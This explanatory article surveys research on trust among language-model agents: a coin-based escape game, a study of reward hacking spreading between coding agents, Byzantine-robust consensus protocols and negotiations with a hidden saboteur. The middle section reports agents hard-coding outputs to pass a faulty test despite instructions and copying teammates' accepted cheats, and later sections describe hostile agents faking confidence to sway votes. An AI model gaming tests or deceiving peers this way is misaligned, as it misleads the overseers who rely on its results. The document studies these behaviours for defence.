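In Chen's game, four agents must escape from a room. Each knows the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the team escapes when someone volunteers the correct four-part password. The agents can see who has endorsed an answer to each puzzle, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, volunteer a password, or pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently. A wrong password kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. Survivors keep their remaining coins if the team escapes.

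Three agents ran the same language model. The fourth, D, followed a script that made it right or wrong in chosen games. The others could discover D's mistakes only through conflicting endorsements or a failed password.

Some models check a lot even without reason for suspicion, so Chen compared each model with a copy that reasoned normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier ones. Trust is how much less the model with memory checks than its copy. The table gives the average number of checks per game and the share that went to D's puzzle.

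| Model | Checks without memory | Checks when D is always right | Checks after D fails in game 1 | D's share without memory | D's share after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24 percent | 25 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24 percent | 25 percent |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7 percent | 48 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3 percent | 28 percent |
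| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14 percent | 20 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26 percent | 22 percent |

When D was reliable, the first four models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85 percent. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checks less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly cut them at all. Each model played just five series of games when D was reliable and ten for each pattern of failures, so the differences between models are only suggestive.

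An advantage of this measure is that trusting D carries a real risk. But it counts checks on all three teammates, two of which ran the same model as the agent doing the checking, so a fall in the total could reflect growing trust in the whole team and not just in D.

### Who gets the blame

After a failure in the first game, most models trusted their partner less than they would have trusted a reliable one. Sonnet was an exception and made the same number of checks in both cases. When D was right for three games and then failed twice, both Claude models began checking more again. In the games where D was right, Opus made an average of 2.5 checks and Sonnet 2.9.

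Chen distinguishes models that aim their renewed checks at the culprit, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from those that check the whole team, such as Opus and Sonnet. The shares in the table support this distinction, but the totals make it less sharp. After the early failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 0.8 more checks per game on D's puzzle than it did with a reliable D, and about 1.4 more on the others. Opus also directed about half of its extra checks at agents that had done nothing wrong. Checking these agents is milder than a false exclusion, but it still leaves the team, including its honest members, with fewer coins and less time.

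### Two failures together or apart

The timing of D's failures also mattered. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet directed 57 percent of its checks at D in the games where D was right. When D failed in games 1 and 5, it directed only 24 percent at D, about the same as after a single failure. For Opus, the figures were 53 and 37 percent.

A method that counts evidence would not predict this, because nine correct answers and two wrong ones give D a beta score of 0.77 in any order. A forgetting factor would make the failure in game 5 count for more by the end, because it is more recent. Chen suggests that models remember a partner's record as a story, in which two failures establish that D is unreliable only if they are consecutive. A Bayesian observer might also take consecutive failures as a sign of a lasting fault, but nine correct answers in a row should then suggest that the fault is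 gone.

The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because when D failed in games 1 and 5, the average includes games 2 to 4, before D's second failure. If Opus aimed a quarter of its checks at D in those games, as it did after a single failure, the figure for the later games would be about 43 percent instead of 37. The same correction makes almost no difference for Sonnet.

The effect of consecutive failures also depended on when they happened. Opus was less suspicious of D in the last three games if D had failed in games 4 and 5 than if it had failed in games 1 and 2. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern, as if a betrayal after a good start were worse than a bad start.

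Chen also found that models took longer to trust D after a failure than when D had a clean record. This needn't be a bias. Suppose an agent with four coins cares only about its own score and has only D's answer left to check. If that answer is wrong with probability p, volunteering without checking earns 4 × (1 − p) coins on average, while checking first earns 3. If we ignore the risk of losing a round, the agent should check only when p is above 1/4. With the beta score, p falls below 1/4 after three correct answers from a new partner, but only after six if the partner's first answer was wrong.

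### What distrust costs

GPT-5.1 had the highest average score under every pattern of failures, from 3.8 coins when D was reliable to 2.6 when D failed three times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash never averaged more than 1.2. Across the series in which D failed, GPT-5.1 made 1.9 checks per game and survived 84 percent of the time, while Flash made 5.6 and survived 44 percent. Almost all of Flash's deaths happened because nobody volunteered, and only 1 percent because it volunteered a wrong password.

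Constant checking was therefore a poor safety policy in this game. But the rules penalize delay heavily, and D was wrong in at most 3 of 11 games. More checks might help a team with a more persistent saboteur. Trust also doesn't fully explain who survived. Gemini 3.1 Pro came to trust a reliable partner and GPT-5.4-mini mostly didn't, yet both survived about 74 percent of the time when D was unreliable.

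### Learning to cheat from a teammate

Chen's models responded to a teammate's failures by checking more. A teammate's misconduct can also change an agent's own conduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty. For instance, the test might expect 7 when the right answer was 8, so correct code would fail. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned 7 for that one input. The instructions forbade this and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone.

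In teams, agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted, with labels showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents whose record included an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. These teams may have differed in other ways, such as which problem they were working on. A later experiment avoided this difficulty by planting the cheats:

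| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44 percent | 96 percent |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 percent | 86 percent |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17 percent | 58 percent |

The starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna is much higher than 7 percent, probably because the model read a sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that sentence, while 4 of 68 team members cheated when the record was empty and the sentence was absent.

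Some models followed their teammates, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

### Permission or instruction

Vaid considers two reasons why agents copy a cheat that the group has accepted. They may infer that the group tolerates cheating, and the example also shows them how to do it. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, the share of agents who cheated fell from 96 to 68 percent. Permission therefore affects whether agents cheat, but most still did after learning that the group had withdrawn it.

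An AI reviewer was only partly effective too. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats in the record also cheated.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82 percent if the record showed that the system had accepted it. In a test without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheat and no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

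Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over the next three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 percent. Cheating didn't spread on a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

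Less controlled cases also suggest that cheating can spread between agents. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, a shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, and agents looking for useful techniques found fraudulent ones there. But Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says that in another incident, the agents probably found the message board that spread bad conduct only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's planted cheats are better evidence that seeing a cheat can itself cause cheating.

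### When conduct isn't a fixed trait

These results are a problem for any method that estimates a peer's honesty and assumes it stays the same. Suppose an agent did 100 jobs alone and cheated on 7. Its beta score is 0.92, so the group gives it a large weight. If the agent then joins a team whose record contains an accepted act of cheating, it may cheat more than nine times in ten. The score was accurate for the agent's work alone but doesn't predict its behavior in that team.

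How much a single cheat should lower trust in a peer also depends on what the peer has seen. Suppose a peer is either an ordinary agent like Vaid's or a saboteur that cheats 95 percent of the time, and the odds are 4 to 1 that it is ordinary. If it cheats while working alone, the likelihood ratio is 0.07/0.95, and the probability that it is ordinary drops from 80 to 23 percent. If it cheats after seeing an accepted cheat, the ratio is 0.94/0.95, and the probability stays at almost 80 percent. An observer who doesn't know what the agents have seen could mistake a whole team of ordinary agents for saboteurs.

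Excluding the first cheater may also come too late to stop the cheat from spreading. Setting its weight to zero removes its vote, but other agents can still copy its work if that work stays in the shared record. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats would stop the spread. Agents that learn the same cheat are no longer independent, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right.

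Permanent exclusion may be the wrong remedy for the agents that copied a cheat. When Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Starting a new conversation with the same model therefore removed most of the effect, so a group could largely restore such an agent without banning the model.

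A group could keep separate trust scores for different conditions, as Jlassi and colleagues' program does for different domains. One score might cover work a member does alone, and another might cover work it does after seeing a partner cheat. But the group would have to know which conditions matter, and few people would have guessed that a sentence explaining how the system accepts code could matter so much.

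## Language models that pool their answers

A trust score helps little if a peer behaves differently in a new setting, as the agents in Vaid's experiments did. When several language models answer the same question, an agent can judge a peer's answer instead of relying on a trust score. One recent design weights answers by the sender's stated confidence, another by the sender's past contributions, and a third by the receiver's own assessment of the answer. Researchers have tested these designs mostly on questions with known answers, such as school mathematics.

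### Confidence stated by the sender

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, propose a protocol called CP-WBFT, in which every answer comes with a confidence between 0 and 1. It has two steps:

1. An agent that hears a neighbour with higher confidence than its own adopts that neighbour's answer.
2. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only if there is a tie.

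The second step chooses the answer r that maximises

(1 / n_r) × Σ C_i

where n_r is the number of agents supporting r, C_i is agent i's confidence, and the sum runs over those supporters.

Suppose six agents answer 12 with a confidence of 0.9, and a seventh answers 15 with a confidence of 1. If they all receive one another's answers, the six switch to 15. Even if they didn't switch, 15 would win because its confidence is higher. A single agent can therefore overrule any number of others by reporting higher confidence.

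Zheng and colleagues measure a model's confidence by asking the model for it and, separately, by reading it from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while writing. They average these numbers over the whole answer, compress them, and pass them to a classifier trained on right and wrong answers. On new questions, the classifier was correct about 85 percent of the time for grade-school mathematics and at least 93 percent for safety questions, which test whether a model can tell harmless requests from dangerous ones.

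In the main tests, six of the seven agents were "Byzantine", and each task had ten questions. When all seven could hear one another, the hidden-state method raised their average accuracy from 14 to 100 percent on both tasks. Stated confidence raised it from 70 to 90 percent in mathematics, but only from 26 to 30 percent on safety questions.

However, the Byzantine agents were weaker models that followed the protocol and reported their confidence honestly. Zheng and colleagues also picked questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong. Even so, the agents' accuracy averaged 70 percent before any exchange, so the six Byzantine agents were right at least 65 percent of the time in that test. Zheng and colleagues say their system exceeds the classical one-third limit, but that limit applies when agents may lie. Their results show that the protocol can find the best-informed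 agent in an honest group.

Hidden states are harder to fake than a stated number, but only if the group runs all the models itself, because an agent on a stranger's computer could report any reading.

### Credit for past contributions

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a credibility score based on how it affected the team's earlier answers. Scores start at a default such as 0.5. After each question, the system updates them:

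new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

The reward runs from −1 for a bad team answer to 1 for a good one. The contribution is the agent's share in producing the answer, and η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1, an agent with a score of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.4 to a completely wrong answer drops to 0.48.

If the agents don't talk to one another, the system can measure each agent's contribution by its Shapley value. This is the average change in reward from adding the agent's answer, taken over every possible order of adding the answers. With five agents, this means evaluating 32 sets of answers. If the agents do talk, each set would require a new conversation, so a judge model reads the discussion and divides the credit instead.

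The scores then affect the next answer in one of two ways. A coordinator model can receive the scores along with the agents' answers, or a program can convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, average the lists, weighted by credibility, and return the answer whose list is closest to that average.

The worked examples in the paper don't quite follow the printed formula. They fit a version that first subtracts an equal share (0.2 in a team of five) from each agent's contribution. Under this version, agents that contributed less than that share to a wrong answer gain credibility. In one example, the team answered C when the right answer was D. An agent that had switched to D by the end lost credibility because the judge had rated its contribution at 0.25, above the equal share. An agent that had answered C throughout kept almost the same score.

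Most of the tests used teams of five small models, three of which were told to mislead the others. GPT-4o mini was the judge. Credibility scores usually helped the coordinator. With Qwen2.5 agents, for instance, they raised its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 65 to 75.5 percent. On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics, the coordinator's accuracy with the scores stayed near 31 percent with one to four hostile agents, while its accuracy without them never exceeded 24 percent.

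But a plain majority vote did better on the grade-school problems, even though most of the team was hostile. One reason is that the hostile agents sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion. The method also depends heavily on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the much smaller LLaMA 3.2, Qwen2.5's accuracy on these problems dropped by 54 percent.

On programming problems, even GPT-4o mini often approved code that didn't work. A single agent solved 32 percent of 50 sampled problems before any discussion, while the team with credibility scores solved at most 16 percent. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a group with a judge good enough to fix this might do better to give the judge the task.

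### Dropping extremes without judging anyone

The discarding rule that A and B could use to protect themselves from C is older and requires neither a judge nor a record. Each agent drops up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below its own, then averages the rest with its own value. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) calls this rule Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (W-MSR).

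F is the largest number of misbehaving neighbours that any honest agent may have. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) points out that nobody has to identify these neighbours.

Suppose A, B, D and E are honest and start at 10, 20, 30 and 40, while C always reports 100. All five can hear one another, F is 1, and agents weight the remaining values equally.

| Agent | Own value | Values dropped | Values averaged | New value |
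|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 25 |
| B | 20 | 10 and 100 | 20, 30, 40 | 30 |
| D | 30 | 10 and 100 | 20, 30, 40 | 30 |
| E | 40 | 10 and 100 | 20, 30, 40 | 30 |

In the next round A moves to 28.75 while the others stay at 30, and A then keeps approaching 30. C's 100 never enters anyone's average. But the honest agents' starting values average 25, and the group settles 5 above that because three honest agents dropped A's honest value along with C's.

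C would have more influence if it reported a less extreme value. If it reported 40, E would keep that value and move to 32.5 instead of 30. But C can't pull the honest agents outside the range of their starting values, 10 to 40.

### Robust networks

The rule can fail if agents have too few links to the rest of the network. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, describe a network with two equal clusters. Each agent hears every agent in its own cluster and exactly one in the other. Suppose each cluster has four agents, one cluster starts at 10 and the other at 20, and F is 1. Each agent drops the only value it hears from the other cluster, so no agent ever changes its value, even if all eight are honest. Yet this network has a connectivity of 4, which is enough to tolerate one faulty agent under Dolev's limit.

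Robustness is the relevant property here. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty groups of agents that share no members, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. The two-cluster network is only 1-robust, because each agent has just one neighbour outside its cluster.

If every honest agent has at most F misbehaving neighbours, the honest agents reach agreement under W-MSR in any (2F + 1)-robust network. An agent with 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group can drop 2F values and still use a value from one of them. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) notes that in some 2F-robust networks the honest agents never agree. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) reports a computer-checked proof of W-MSR's convergence results.

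If every agent can hear every other, a network of n agents is r-robust, where r is n/2 rounded up. The five agents in the example therefore form a 3-robust network, which is just enough for F = 1.

### Scoring the answer

An answer's closeness to the others is often a poor sign that it is right. If the correct answer to a problem is 60, then 59 is as wrong as 6,000, and "true" and "false" have no middle value. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the rule of dropping extreme values with Self-Anchored Consensus, in which agents drop answers with low scores.

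Each agent i first answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. In every round it then reads its neighbours' answers and gives each neighbour j a score s_ij. To do this, it solves the problem again, compares the result with j's answer, and returns a single number. The filter works as follows:

L_i = the neighbours j for which s_ij < s_ii

R_i = all neighbours except the F lowest-scoring members of L_i

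If L_i has F members or fewer, the agent drops them all. It then reads the answers from R_i and their scores, and decides whether to change its own answer. Its instructions are to prefer high-scoring answers but to keep its current answer if it believes that answer is correct.

Suppose F is 3 and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Four of the neighbours' scores are below 0.7, so the agent drops the lowest three and keeps the 0.6. If it had scored its own answer 0.2, it would have dropped only the 0.1. An agent that gives its own answer a low score therefore keeps more of its neighbours' answers.

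A sender can't raise its score by claiming to be confident. A low score also lasts only one round because the agent scores every answer from scratch, whereas the robots' running totals include evidence from earlier rounds.

Self-Anchored Consensus drops at most F answers, while W-MSR drops up to 2F, so it needs only an (F + 1)-robust network. With seven agents who can all hear one another, F can be 3, compared with 1 for W-MSR. But its guarantee is weaker. Lee and colleagues show that every agent has at least one answer left to consider, that information can still spread through the network, and that a reliable agent keeps no answer scoring below the lowest score it gives any reliable agent's answer. These results don't ensure that the group will agree or that high-scoring answers are right.

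### Seven agents, one of them hostile

Lee and colleagues compared their method with CP-WBFT in groups of seven, with four strong agents, two weaker ones and a hostile one that always claimed a confidence of 1. On 100 mathematics problems, the strong agents ran GPT-4o mini and the weaker ones ran GPT-3.5 Turbo. On 30 commonsense questions, the strong agents ran GPT-5 and the weaker ones ran GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after six rounds in which every agent could receive messages from all the others.

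| Questions | Method | All seven agents | Strong agents | Weak agents | Majority vote at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | CP-WBFT | 52.7 → 42.3 | 81 → 50 | 23 → 49 | 43.0 |
| Mathematics | Self-Anchored Consensus | 53.7 → 54.1 | 81 → 78 | 26 → 34 | 80.0 |
| Commonsense | CP-WBFT | 69.0 → 14.3 | 85 → 17 | 72 → 17 | 16.7 |
| Commonsense | Self-Anchored Consensus | 69.5 → 69.5 | 83 → 82 | 77 → 80 | 83.3 |

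The averages for all seven agents include the hostile one, which was always wrong, so they could not exceed 86 percent. Under CP-WBFT, one falsely reported confidence was enough to make the group's answers to most of the commonsense questions wrong. It did less damage in mathematics, probably because many honest agents also reported a confidence of 1 and so had no reason to switch answers.

The results clearly show that relying on stated confidence is unsafe when an agent may lie about it. They show less about how well Self-Anchored Consensus resists attack, because the hostile agent's answers were a weak model's replies to unrelated questions, which other agents should find easy to reject. Lee and colleagues also replaced the two weak models with hostile agents in a test on 30 problems. The final majority vote was right on 83 percent of the problems with one hostile agent and 93 percent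 with three, though two other networks showed no clear trend. The weak models' honest mistakes may have been at least as harmful as these attacks.

The method mostly protected strong agents from harm rather than improving them. In the mathematics test, the final vote was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for a strong agent working alone. Smaller open models gained more. On 500 mathematics problems, their strong agents improved from 68 to 72 percent and their weak ones from 42 to 55 percent.

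In a test with four GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three hostile ones, exchanging answers lowered accuracy. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents solved every competition problem on their own, but only 93 percent after using Self-Anchored Consensus and 10 percent after using CP-WBFT. A simple vote on the first answers would have been right every time, since four correct agents outnumber three hostile ones, but Lee and colleagues didn't include such a vote in their comparison. It would also take far fewer model calls than six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus, which take 91 calls per question with seven agents.

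### Choosing whom to listen to

Much of the cost comes from every agent reading every other agent's answer. One remedy is to remove links while keeping the network robust. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) shows how to build networks that are as robust as possible with the fewest links, and Self-Anchored Consensus worked about as well on one of these. Another is to let each agent choose a few peers in every round, as Gou and Liu (2026) do in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*. Their system, DySCo, rates how useful it would be for agent i to hear from agent j:

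usefulness = 0.30 × trust in j + 0.20 × j's confidence + 0.25 × disagreement + 0.15 × relevance − 0.10 × cost

On multiple-choice questions, disagreement is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. In the main tests, each agent received input from the two highest-rated peers.

After each round, the system updates its trust in each agent:

new trust = λ × old trust + (1 − λ) × (ρ × check + (1 − ρ) × agreement)

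The check is a score that another model, or a tool such as a calculator, gives the agent's reasoning. Agreement measures how closely the agent's answer matches the majority's. λ controls how slowly trust changes, and ρ controls how much the check counts compared with agreement. In the final vote, an agent's weight is its trust multiplied by its stated confidence.

Gou and Liu tested groups of six agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, on 300 questions from each of three sets. On grade-school mathematics, DySCo answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 82 percent when every agent heard all the others, and used less than a third as much text. Accuracy was 80.5 percent with peers chosen at random and 81.8 percent with peers chosen by trust alone, so considering disagreement as well as trust helped.

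None of these agents was hostile, and seeking out disagreement could lead agents to listen to a liar. Leaving aside relevance and cost, a peer with no trust that disagrees and claims full confidence gets a rating of 0.45, while a fully trusted peer that agrees and reports a confidence of 0.7 gets 0.44. The listener sees the liar's low trust level and has instructions to treat its message only as an objection to check, but this again requires an agent that can check it.

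Gou and Liu also warn that agents who are lucky or confident in early rounds may gain trust and then dominate. Rewarding agreement with the majority makes this worse, because an agent can lose trust for being the only one to get the answer right.

### Judging messages or senders

An agent that judges messages doesn't need a peer's history. A newcomer can persuade the group with its first good answer, and one bad answer doesn't exclude an honest peer from later discussions. A saboteur gains nothing by building a good record before it lies.

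This works only if the receiver can evaluate the report. If C reports the temperature in a room that nobody else can enter, A can check whether the number is plausible but not whether it is true. A then has to rely on information about C, such as the accuracy of C's earlier readings.

An agent can also combine both kinds of evidence with Bayes' rule. Suppose 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones pass its check. If an unknown peer is as likely to be right as wrong, an answer that passes has 3 to 1 odds of being right. A failed check divides the starting odds by 7, since 70 percent of wrong answers fail but only 10 percent of right ones do.

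The malicious forecaster is right 98 times in 100, so the odds that an answer is correct start at 49 to 1 and are still 7 to 1 after a failed check. The agent would therefore accept a lie when the forecaster has something to gain from it. To avoid this, the agent would have to give the record less weight whenever the forecaster might benefit from lying.

Judging messages doesn't prevent Sybil attacks either. In Self-Anchored Consensus, an agent can drop at most F answers. If F is 3 and one attacker controls four of an agent's neighbours, the agent has to keep at least one of the attacker's answers, however low its score.

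### When agents can't tell which answers are right

An agent that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right answer. Suppose a weak agent scores its own wrong answer 0.9. It also gives 0.9 to another weak agent that made the same mistake, 0.3 to each of four strong agents with the right answer, and 0.1 to a hostile agent. If F is 3, the weak agent drops the hostile answer and two of the right ones. That leaves two right answers scored 0.3 and one copy of its own mistake scored 0.9, so it will probably not change its mind.

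Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent can get stuck like this, and their results suggest it may be common. In the mathematics test, the weak agents had four neighbours who were right about 80 percent of the time, but their own accuracy rose only from 26 to 34 percent.

Agents that make the same errors cause a different problem. If seven agents are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority vote is right 87 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70 percent when they are copies that fail on the same questions. Having the copies check one another's answers may not help, because a copy that misreads a question when answering is likely to misread it again when checking. Different models are more likely to notice the mistake, unless they all learned it from similar training data.

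W-MSR doesn't help here either. If more than F of an agent's neighbours make the same honest mistake, some of their values can survive the filter.

### Questions with no answer key

Some of the 30 commonsense questions hardly had a right answer. One asked what is in the background as a man throws a javelin. The expected answer was bleachers on a hot, sunny day, and one of the answers counted as wrong was a large crowd with kites flying. An agent's score for a peer's answer to such a question mostly reflects whether the two made the same guess.

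This problem is more serious for moral questions. If an agent thinks lying to protect a colleague is always wrong, it will give low scores to answers that permit it. Self-Anchored Consensus would drop those answers first, just as Ana gave zero weight to committee members who disagreed with her. But the agent reads each answer again in the next round, so a better argument could still persuade it. Credibility scoring has a similar problem, because the reward would depend on the judge's moral views. Gou and Liu say that DySCo's signals don't always reflect the quality of an answer to a question about values, and recommend human review where preserving dissent is important.

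Stated confidence can mislead. In Zheng and colleagues' safety test, the models were instructed to report how sure they were that they should answer a request, with a number near 1 meaning "definitely answer" and a number near 0 meaning "definitely don't". CP-WBFT follows the highest number, so one agent willing to help would override six that were certain the request was dangerous. That didn't matter in this test, because all ten requests were harmless, but it would be a serious flaw in a real safety system.

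De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) argue in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that any system that adds up scores lets enough support outweigh an objection. If five agents rate a plan 0.9 and a sixth rates it 0 because it would injure someone, the average is 0.75 and the plan may go ahead. A veto would protect against this, but it would also let one saboteur block every plan. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz looked for a compromise in which some objections stand however much support a proposal has. In a single trial with six technical proposals, the first version of their protocol accepted two and a revised version accepted three. The trial included no agents that objected in bad faith.

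W-MSR has an advantage on moral questions because it doesn't require a known correct answer. If agents rate how wrong an action is from 0 to 10, the rule keeps the result within the range of the honest agents' starting ratings, even if there is no correct rating. However, it works only for views that fit on a scale, and it would discard the rating of a lone agent who had noticed a harm that everyone else had missed.

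## Language-model negotiators with a hidden saboteur

Parties to a negotiation want different things, so no deal is correct for all of them the way an answer to a mathematics problem is. Each party can work out what a deal is worth to itself, but must guess whether a peer that keeps refusing wants better terms or no deal at all. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn from experience which of these a peer wants, and whether knowing this helps them reach agreement.

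Five agents negotiated 20 games in a row. In one game, the delivery company SkyDrop wanted a permit for freight hubs in Chicago. The other parties were the city's transport department, a privacy coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board. Each game had five issues with four options each, so there were 1,024 possible deals. Each party had private scores for the options, adding up to at most 100, and a minimum score that it received if there was no deal.

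The parties took turns proposing a deal, and the other four voted on it without seeing one another's votes. A deal needed four of the five votes, with the proposer counted as accepting, so a single rejection could not block it. The game ended when a deal passed or after 15 rounds without one.

The aviation safety board was the saboteur. Its secret minimum was above 100, so no deal could satisfy it, but it had a cover story with plausible priorities. In the main setting, SkyDrop and the transport department were hard bargainers and the other two honest parties were more flexible. In a second setting, only SkyDrop was a hard bargainer. Every game had at least seven deals that met all four honest parties' minimums, and those parties could have passed any of these deals without the saboteur.

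The design builds on *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), in which six GPT-4 agents negotiated a single game. With one saboteur, the share of games ending in agreement fell from 81 percent to about 60 percent. However, *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) found that agents did equally well in that game without communicating. Sarker and colleagues changed the rules so that votes decide each proposal, but success in such games may still depend less on persuasion than it appears to.

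The experiments covered six model configurations and focused on two, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, both with reasoning enabled. Models without reasoning often accepted deals below their own minimum. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning, already agreed in about 95 percent of games, so trust could hardly raise their agreement rates.

### Sabotage or hard bargaining?

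Suppose a deal in the Chicago game gives SkyDrop 68 points, 6 more than its minimum. Its favourite option on noise controls would raise its score to 85, so it may reject the deal to press for that option. The board rejects the same deal because it wants no deal at all. Each gives a reason that fits its stated priorities, and the others see two similar rejections.

A single rejection is therefore weak evidence. In the main setting without trust scores, Grok's hard bargainers rejected 81 percent of the proposals that met their own minimum. If a saboteur rejected 95 percent, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.85, and one rejection would lower the probability that a peer is honest only from 80 to 77 percent. An acceptance is also weak evidence, because the saboteur was told it could look cooperative by voting with the majority whenever its own vote wouldn't change the result.

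### Three ways of forming trust

After each game, every agent read the public record and updated its trust score for each peer, which started at 0.5. The agents carried only these scores from one game to the next. Sarker and colleagues compared three methods.

The first is the beta reputation score with a forgetting factor of 0.9. The model counts good and bad acts, and a program calculates the score. Keeping a commitment is a good act. It is a bad act to demand an option and then reject it without explanation when someone offers it. Being firm or rejecting offers doesn't by itself count against a peer. Each game adds one unit of evidence in total, so a peer with three good acts and one bad one in the first game scores 1.75/3, or 0.58.

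The second method is a rubric with five measures:

- how often the peer voted no when a deal failed by one vote
- how much support the peer's own proposals received
- how often it rejected deals that at most one other voter rejected
- how often its own proposals failed by one vote
- how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities

The model sets the weight of each measure and combines the measures into an obstruction score between 0 and 1. The new trust score is 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times (1 − obstruction). If SkyDrop and the board both reject a deal that everyone else accepts, the first and third measures count equally against both.

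In the third method, free judgement, the model chooses its own criteria for rating a peer's conduct in each game, then updates the score from that rating with the same formula. In Gemini's and Grok's self-reports, consistency and willingness to compromise together received about three quarters of the weight, and obstruction received at most 3.3 percent.

### Detecting the saboteur

Sarker and colleagues counted the saboteur as detected when an honest agent scored it lower than every honest peer. Random scoring would produce this result a quarter of the time. In the main setting, all three methods detected the saboteur in 82.5 to 100 percent of assessments by the fifth game. Over all 20 games, free judgement worked best for Gemini, at about 98 percent, and the rubric worked best for Grok, at 95 to 97 percent. The beta score came second for both but was the most dependable, with at least 89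 percent in every condition.

*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) found that language models made poor use of a peer's history and relied on superficial cues in the current discussion. It suggests separating the assessment of peers from the decision. Sarker and colleagues' agents assessed peers in a separate step, which may be one reason they did so well.

The beta method ranked the saboteur last but did not identify it as malicious. Honest peers scored 0.75 to 0.80 and the saboteur 0.42 to 0.51, about the same as a stranger. A group that excluded peers below 0.35, as the road-hazard system did, would have kept it. When Grok judged trust freely, with no advice on using the scores, it even gave the saboteur 0.62, because it raised everyone's trust scores.

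The methods also led agents to distrust honest hard bargainers. With the rubric, Gemini ranked an honest peer below the saboteur in about 10 percent of comparisons. When Gemini voted on a proposal from a peer it scored below 0.45, the proposer was usually an honest hard bargainer and was the saboteur less than a third of the time. GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning ranked honest peers below the saboteur in up to 24 percent of comparisons.

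Agents can judge the same record differently. Under free judgement with advice, Grok's hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, while its flexible agents gave it 0.31. The hard bargainers often took the saboteur's steady rejection as reliability, while the flexible agents took it as unwillingness to cooperate. Each party always played the same role, so something else about the parties might explain the difference.

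### When trust raised agreement

Some agents received their scores and a definition of trust, but no advice on using them. Others were also advised that an acceptable deal backed by trusted parties is probably close to the best they can get, and that they should count the votes they could win instead of pursuing one they would never get.

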